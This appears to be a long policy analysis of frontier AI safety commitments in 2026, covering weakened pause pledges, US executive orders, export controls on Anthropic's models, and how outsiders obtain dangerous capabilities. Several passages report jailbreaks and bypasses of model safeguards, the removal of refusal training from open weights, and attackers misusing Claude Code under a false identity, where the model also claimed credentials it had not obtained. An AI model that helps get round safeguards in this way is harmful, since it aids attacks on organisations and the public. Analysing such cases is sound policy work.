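A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. According to the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

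OpenAI wrote such a condition into the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

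OpenAI argues that safeguards achieve less once a rival's unguarded model is available. A criminal who cannot get help from OpenAI will go to the rival, so refusing such requests inconveniences honest users and stops few attacks. This is a respectable argument, and the public acknowledgement makes the clause better than a quiet change of policy.

The argument works for misuse, where an attacker can choose between models, but not for loss of control. A rival's runaway agents do not make OpenAI's agents safer, and a second careless developer adds another chance of an accident. A clause that allowed for this difference would let a company relax its rules against answering dangerous questions while keeping its rules on containing its own agents.

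The condition on overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unguarded model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and that each further unguarded model adds only 0.2 points because most attackers already have what they need. The second, third, fourth and fifth companies to defect can each truthfully say that their own contribution looks too small to be meaningful. Together, they raise the chance to 2.8%, which is 40% higher than when the first company defected.

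The clause also lets a signatory's safeguards depend on what outsiders do. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and a signatory requires 8. If a rival that has signed nothing releases an equally capable model with safeguards of 3, the signatory may drop to 4 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. Other companies with similar clauses can follow. The least careful frontier developer then sets the standard even for companies that promised to do better. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not used the clause, and its decision to shelve a model in September went in the opposite direction.

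Anthropic's change attracted more criticism, because the company had built much of its reputation on its earlier pledge. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed it to pause as needed if its safeguards were not ready. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute call version 3.0, the 2026 revision, a "walk-back on pause commitments" and ask Anthropic to reverse it. They also want numerical thresholds in place of descriptive ones, which a company can interpret in its own favor.

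The case for such a change is Dario Amodei's argument from January 2026 that authoritarian countries would not slow down too. A company that pauses alone loses its influence, its customers and perhaps its best researchers, while its competitors carry on. On this reasoning, an unconditional pledge was a mistake from the start, and withdrawing it is more honest than keeping a promise the company would not honour. In September Amodei called for a joint slowdown, which showed that Anthropic had not given up on restraint.

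Competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and an if-then commitment was supposed to hold exactly when keeping it would hurt. The reviewers called the retreat by all four companies a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The strongest evidence against voluntary commitments would be companies loosening their terms as their models come close to triggering them. The retreat comes close to showing this but does not prove it, because the index does not show that any of the four changed its terms to clear the way for a particular model.

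Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further, saying that companies had abandoned the idea of matching safeguards to capabilities and were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's conduct in September is a counterexample, at least for one model. Russell's claim is easier to defend if he means that the companies have reserved the right to release unsafe systems.

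Some ways out of a commitment do not depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Both arrangements leave the final decision with the people under the most pressure to release. Companies have changed other promises too. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

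### The September accord so far

It is too early to judge whether the signatories of the Joint Commitment will keep their promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published the commitment as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI in general. On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House task force on deadlines for auditors, safety teams, internal controls and board meetings, none of which has yet passed. Stan reports that each company is also due to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December.

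These dates make parts of the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023. But a company can hire an auditor without naming the firm or publishing the auditor's findings. It also writes its own minimum standards, and the White House statement does not require it to show them to anyone. The end of January is only a target for board committees to meet, so a company that misses it will not have broken a promise.

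The wording about auditors has also changed slightly. In September, the external auditor was to check whether a company's controls worked. In the December statement, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as The Jerusalem Post quotes it. That could mean a broader job that includes examining the models themselves, or it could just be looser drafting. The contracts would settle the question if they were published. The roadmaps are the only item the companies have agreed to announce, so they will give outsiders their first real chance to see whether all six have done what they said.

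## Whether government pressure makes voluntary terms binding

None of the voluntary commitments carries a penalty, but the US government has other ways to hurt companies that don't cooperate. Between June and August 2026, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold back another, and wrote secret rules for reviewing future ones. The administration maintained throughout that participation was voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied, though they objected. Whether other developers would comply depends on what the government could take from them, which in some cases is very little.

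### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a test or the Treasury to set up an office. To impose a duty on a private company, the president generally needs a power that Congress has granted in a statute. The next president can also revoke the order by signing another one.

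President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to the White House, as O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. The revocation ended the reporting requirement, although Congress had not changed the statute.

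The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 outlasted the order. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it still tests models under such agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for publishing the results or include every frontier developer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that CAISI also has no authority to restrict a model. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and other officials, but those officials need their own legal authority to act.

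### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no particular statute as authority for the review of models. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
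2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to include organisations that can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

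The developer can decline to take part at any point. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape its operators' control, would not count as a covered model on those grounds, although the voluntary commitments include both dangers.

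The 30-day limit, down from 90 in the May draft, covers only the government's access before a model goes to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before its public release. A model that spent 30 days with the government and 60 with partners would reach the public no sooner than under a 90-day review.

Section 3(c) rules out using the process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. The clause also protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer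 that thought officials had ignored the clause could not sue to enforce it.

Lawyers saw early on that refusing to participate might hurt a company. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty for staying out but warned that a company that did so might do worse in competing for government contracts or for selection as a trusted partner. According to an analysis on Mondaq, participation might prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that declined could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Ten days after the signing, the government used a much stronger tool than these.

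### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June but kept a related model, Mythos 5, for a restricted group. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it would need a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Atlantic Council cites reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off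 both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the capability was not unusual.

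The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department uses these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only weights. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote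 access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

The department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nineteen days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

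- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The promises are no more precise than those of 2023, but breaking them can bring a penalty that the department has shown it will impose. Officials still have no duty to act on a breach, and the terms apply to only one company. Because the two sides negotiated in private, other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

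The pressure led Anthropic to train a new safeguard, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, according to the Free Press Journal. Few of the voluntary promises have led to anything so specific in under three weeks. But Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the new and earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that good, the case for withdrawing the model from every customer was weak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review before the department acted and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

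### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under the controls. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

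OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies. In its announcement, it wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave what Axios described as a "green light", and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day. Later that month, Google said that it, too, had given the government early access to a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

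The June order gave officials no power to make OpenAI wait, and the framework for voluntary reviews did not yet exist. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic. OpenAI has not said so, and it may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to help shape the permanent rules.

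A rough calculation suggests that the threat of a shutdown could have been enough to make OpenAI accept a delay. The request delayed GPT-5.6's general release by 13 days, while Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days. If each day of delay or shutdown costs the same, a company does better to accept the delay when it thinks that refusing carries more than a 68% chance of a shutdown (13/19). But withdrawing a model that customers already depend on probably costs more than launching late, and if it costs twice as much per day, the figure falls to 34%. OpenAI also could not have known on 26 June that the controls on Fable would end within days, so a shutdown must have looked worse then than it does in hindsight.

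### The secret framework

Officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing the framework that the June order had called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At a briefing on 4 August, the White House told these three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, that it would not publish the text. Officials still said they would hold a public event to promote it, Semafor reported.

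Public knowledge of the framework comes from people familiar with the process. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, which they will hold in high-security environments. Developers' own staff would have limited access during the review. Limiting staff access could be valuable if officials apply the rule, since the Hugging Face break-in began in internal tests and the voluntary commitments barely cover how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

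Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes a framework applied in secret under "unknown legal authorities". On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. But it had to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

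The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before officials finished the framework, and the latest is dated 17 September. The government was therefore clearing early customers fairly regularly, and it continued to do so well after the disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6. The index doesn't show how many models or companies were involved.

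The remaining record, the government's answer to the question of legal authority, is a 24 May draft of the executive order with a discussion between White House officials and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A draft order cannot authorise anything, and the order Trump eventually signed disclaims any licensing power. The discussion might identify a statute that the order left out, but nobody outside the government can check.

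The administration defends the secrecy by arguing that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Others have pointed out that the framework was still changing. These reasons have some force for the customer lists and for the hacking tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but they are less convincing for the rules of the process. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none "to hide how the program works".

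Outsiders also have less information than before. Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". In his view, the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it, though no single step creates a licensing system. Conservatives and libertarians have made the same charge. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser, argued in early June that the order would amount to involuntary licensing. By the time the Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) three weeks later, he considered his prediction correct. Adam Thierer, who had warned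 against binding safety treaties, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it might be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

The administration says developers and officials are working together to protect the country's software before criminals can attack it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States in the lead. A senior official told Politico that export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Records in the Protect Democracy case support part of this account, because they indicate that the companies proposed the partners from their own customer lists.

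But the official's explanation helps the critics more than the administration. If Commerce imposed the controls because Anthropic would not cooperate voluntarily, cooperation was not really voluntary. The administration would do better to argue that the bypass was dangerous enough to justify the controls even if Anthropic had cooperated, but it has never published evidence that the danger was that serious.

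This still differs in important ways from ordinary licensing, which bans the release of a product until an official approves it. Here a developer may release a model unless officials persuade it not to or find a statute that lets them stop it. No company is publicly known to have refused a request under the finished framework, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The June controls are the nearest precedent, but their legal basis is doubtful. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn them, arguing, among other things, that they went beyond the government's powers.

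In other respects, a company might prefer a licence. A licence applicant can normally read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. Ball complained mainly that nobody, including the officials who would give approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. Anthropic, the company that suffered most in June, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

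*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the most favourable reading of the order. It treats the hacking benchmark as a first step towards a mandatory system, because regulators cannot sensibly restrict dangerous models until they can measure the danger. That may be the order's most useful legacy, but the strongest use of government power so far did not depend on the benchmark. Commerce acted against Fable 5 seven weeks before the benchmark was due, after another company's researchers had raised the alarm.

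Government pressure could also discourage the openness that voluntary commitments are supposed to promote. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown. A developer that finds a flaw in its own safeguards would then have a reason to fix it without telling anyone, and other developers whose models have the same flaw might not learn of it. The Council's proposed remedies include public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of harm, an appeal, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. It thinks that the executive branch could publish criteria immediately, but that only Congress could make the protections last.

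### Whom secrecy and discretion favour

Just Security's article on the order, published before the shutdown of Fable 5, predicted that the process would suit the largest companies. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It does not define a trusted partner, so companies have reason to build relationships with the officials who choose the partners. A leading developer could gain a government endorsement, a role in writing the rules and some protection from new competitors. On this argument, large companies might prefer informal dealings with the White House to a comprehensive law if they were confident of their access.

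The events of June fit this theory poorly, since the first two companies to come under pressure were among the largest in the industry, and both objected. Anthropic's insider status did not keep its best models on the market. The events of August fit better, since three leading developers commented on the draft while most of the industry never saw it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Government discretion can hurt a large company that falls out of favour and still help large companies as a group, because small ones may never get a meeting.

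It also lets officials ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration standing between a developer and its revenue can "extract concessions", starting with reasonable ones. Conner imagines a president secretly approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the present secrecy would make it very hard to discover.

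Government pressure can make a company's voluntary safety commitments harder to keep as well as harder to break, and it has already worked against at least one kind of safety limit. Early in 2026, during a dispute over the terms for military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the administration as having retaliated against AI companies for holding "red lines" on the use of their technology.

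In that case, a federal judge found on 28 August that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling came about half a year after the dispute began. Both June restrictions ended within three weeks, so officials can impose a costly delay and lift it long before a judge decides whether it was lawful. Companies that want good relations with the government also have little reason to keep suing once their models are back on sale.

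### Open-weight, small and foreign developers

Anthropic was easy for officials to pressure because it is an American company and could switch off both models within hours, since they run on servers it controls or rents. Developers that publish their weights cannot switch off a model after release. A government can ask them to delay publication, but a letter like the one Anthropic received, three days after release, would come too late.

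The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Nolan's sources described it as covering only closed models, and even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model for review. In early August the administration was considering extending it to open-weight models, The Daily Signal reported. The government would also have weaker legal grounds for forcing these developers to take part. American export rules generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also classify restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a government order blocking speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Mark and Scher put restrictions on remote access to models in the same category, so Anthropic might have been able to raise a similar objection.

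Some open-weight developers have other business that the government can threaten. Nvidia, for example, publishes models but needs the Commerce Department's permission to export its most advanced chips to China. Its staff attended the August meetings. A research group or start-up that publishes weights and sells nothing to the government has much less to lose.

Small developers may stay out of the reviews more from lack of information than from refusal. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that had not been briefed would not take part because they knew too little about the reviews. A small company may also lack staff with security clearances, or be unable to delay its main product for a month. Few small developers currently have a model that would qualify, so their absence probably reduces safety only modestly for now. The commercial harm could come sooner. Small and open-source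 developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models with government approval, which would penalise companies that were never offered a review.

The pressure is weakest on foreign developers. Nolan noted that the framework seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of these companies needs an American licence to publish a model from China. American officials could discourage domestic businesses from using the models or try to deny the companies chips, but they cannot call the companies to a briefing and expect them to wait 30 days.

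In June, the pressure affected an American company's foreign customers. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. If European customers switch to open-weight models they can run themselves, including Chinese ones, fewer of the models in use will come from companies that American officials can influence.

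## How outsiders obtain dangerous capabilities

An outsider that wants a model that can hack well or help with a biological weapon has five options. It can train the model itself, download somebody else's, copy a stronger model's abilities from its outputs, steal the weights, or sign up as a customer under a false name. Signatories can do a lot about theft and customers who use false names, but very little about a rival that trains its own model and publishes it.

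### Training a comparable model

Voluntary commitments made in Washington do not stop a company in Beijing from training a model, and low revenue may not either. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai could also draw on investors, who valued it at about $65 billion by July.

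GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the result as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. (An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw.)

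Z.ai agreed at Seoul to respect its own risk thresholds, but it missed the deadline for publishing them, so nobody can show that GLM-5.3 crossed one. The larger obstacle for Chinese developers is a shortage of advanced chips, which results from American export law rather than any company's promise.

### Downloading a model and removing its safeguards

A criminal group with little money does better to download a model that somebody else has trained. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

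Outsiders can get dangerous help from some open models with little or no tampering. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, without stating a bad purpose, it refused none. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it sells a competing product, but the two government institutes had found similar weaknesses in earlier open models.

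Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to start renting out access to such models, as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords, which would mean attackers didn't need their own hardware.

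The voluntary commitments barely hinder this route, since none of them forbids publishing weights. A Seoul signatory is barred from publishing a dangerous model only if it sets a threshold that rules this out. As a precaution, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai conceded it would have no control over the model after releasing them. A developer can also leave hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did in October, which is harder for a user to undo.

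### Distillation

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor, but the technique is common and not illegal in itself, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

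On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American AI models on an "industrial scale". The agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity.

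China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). PC Gamer reported that when the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander" and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. In talks in July, however, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. These replies are compatible if Beijing objects to the charge of theft more than to the description of what its companies do.

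Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the American agencies described it as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and no defender of Beijing, also called it only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

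The published quantities don't show how much copying helps. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that a large model reads in training, but a good worked answer from a stronger model can teach far more than the same length of ordinary text. The history of Mythos Preview is better evidence. Anthropic never put that model on open sale, so Chinese developers could not easily query it in bulk, yet Z.ai nearly matched its ability to build exploits in less than five months. That suggests Z.ai could do a good deal without copying Mythos Preview, though it could still have copied other strong models that were on sale by then, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

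Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, better detection should lengthen the capability lag within a year or so. If the lag stays the same, the people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several are more likely to be right.

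None of the voluntary commitments mentions distillation prominently, and the promise to protect weights does not cover outputs. At least two of the six accused companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are Seoul signatories. American companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent distillation anyway, but any customer who can question a model can also record its answers, so the companies must choose between selling access to a model and keeping it reasonably safe from copying.

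### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model immediately and could remove its safeguards as easily as if the developer had published it. A state would still need a lot of advanced chips to run the model for many users, but a small hacking unit would need far fewer.

The 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights is meant to prevent theft. Most signatories disclose so little about their security that the public can say little about how well it works. In the nearest public case, which involved trade secrets, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. The lack of a more serious case is weak evidence of good security, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would keep quiet about it and the victim might never know.

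Any policy of withholding a model depends on the company keeping the weights secure. When a company withholds its most dangerous model from the public, the weights become more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because stealing them is the quickest way to get the same capability.

### Becoming a customer under a false identity

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into organisations. In a report that November, the company said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests. They targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

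Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. During an investigation of about ten days, Anthropic banned accounts and warned victims. The attribution to China is the company's own assessment.

Distillation can involve false identities on a much larger scale. The April 2026 White House memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that helped the companies avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

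A signatory keeps the most control when outsiders use its models through accounts on its own service. It can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and tighten its safeguards after an attack. The Seoul commitments call for safeguards of this kind above a company's thresholds, and the information-sharing promises of 2023 and 2026 should help companies warn each other. The commitments cover customer identity checks in much less detail. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. A spy or criminal they turn away can still download an open-weight model, but is then limited to what that model can do.

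### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one is a fair measure of how long a poorly funded outsider has to wait for a dangerous capability. States with good laboratories may wait less, since they may have unpublished models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several other leading open models were between two and six months behind at launch. Amazon, an American signatory,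 released one of the slower ones, Ergo, on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrived at a similar figure from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla found that the gap reopens with each cycle of releases.

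The government institutes tested hacking separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and also ran them on simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, and got as far on the networks as one from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on harder networks with better defences, and concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) that the gap had "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's hacking index and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open one.

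| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
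| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached a score earlier with private models, which matters when a company withholds a model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April but sold nothing of the same class to the public until June, so a method that counts only public models would date the capability two months too late.

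### Why an overall score can mislead

A general index averages many skills, so it can hide the fact that a model is close to the frontier on some and far behind on others. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

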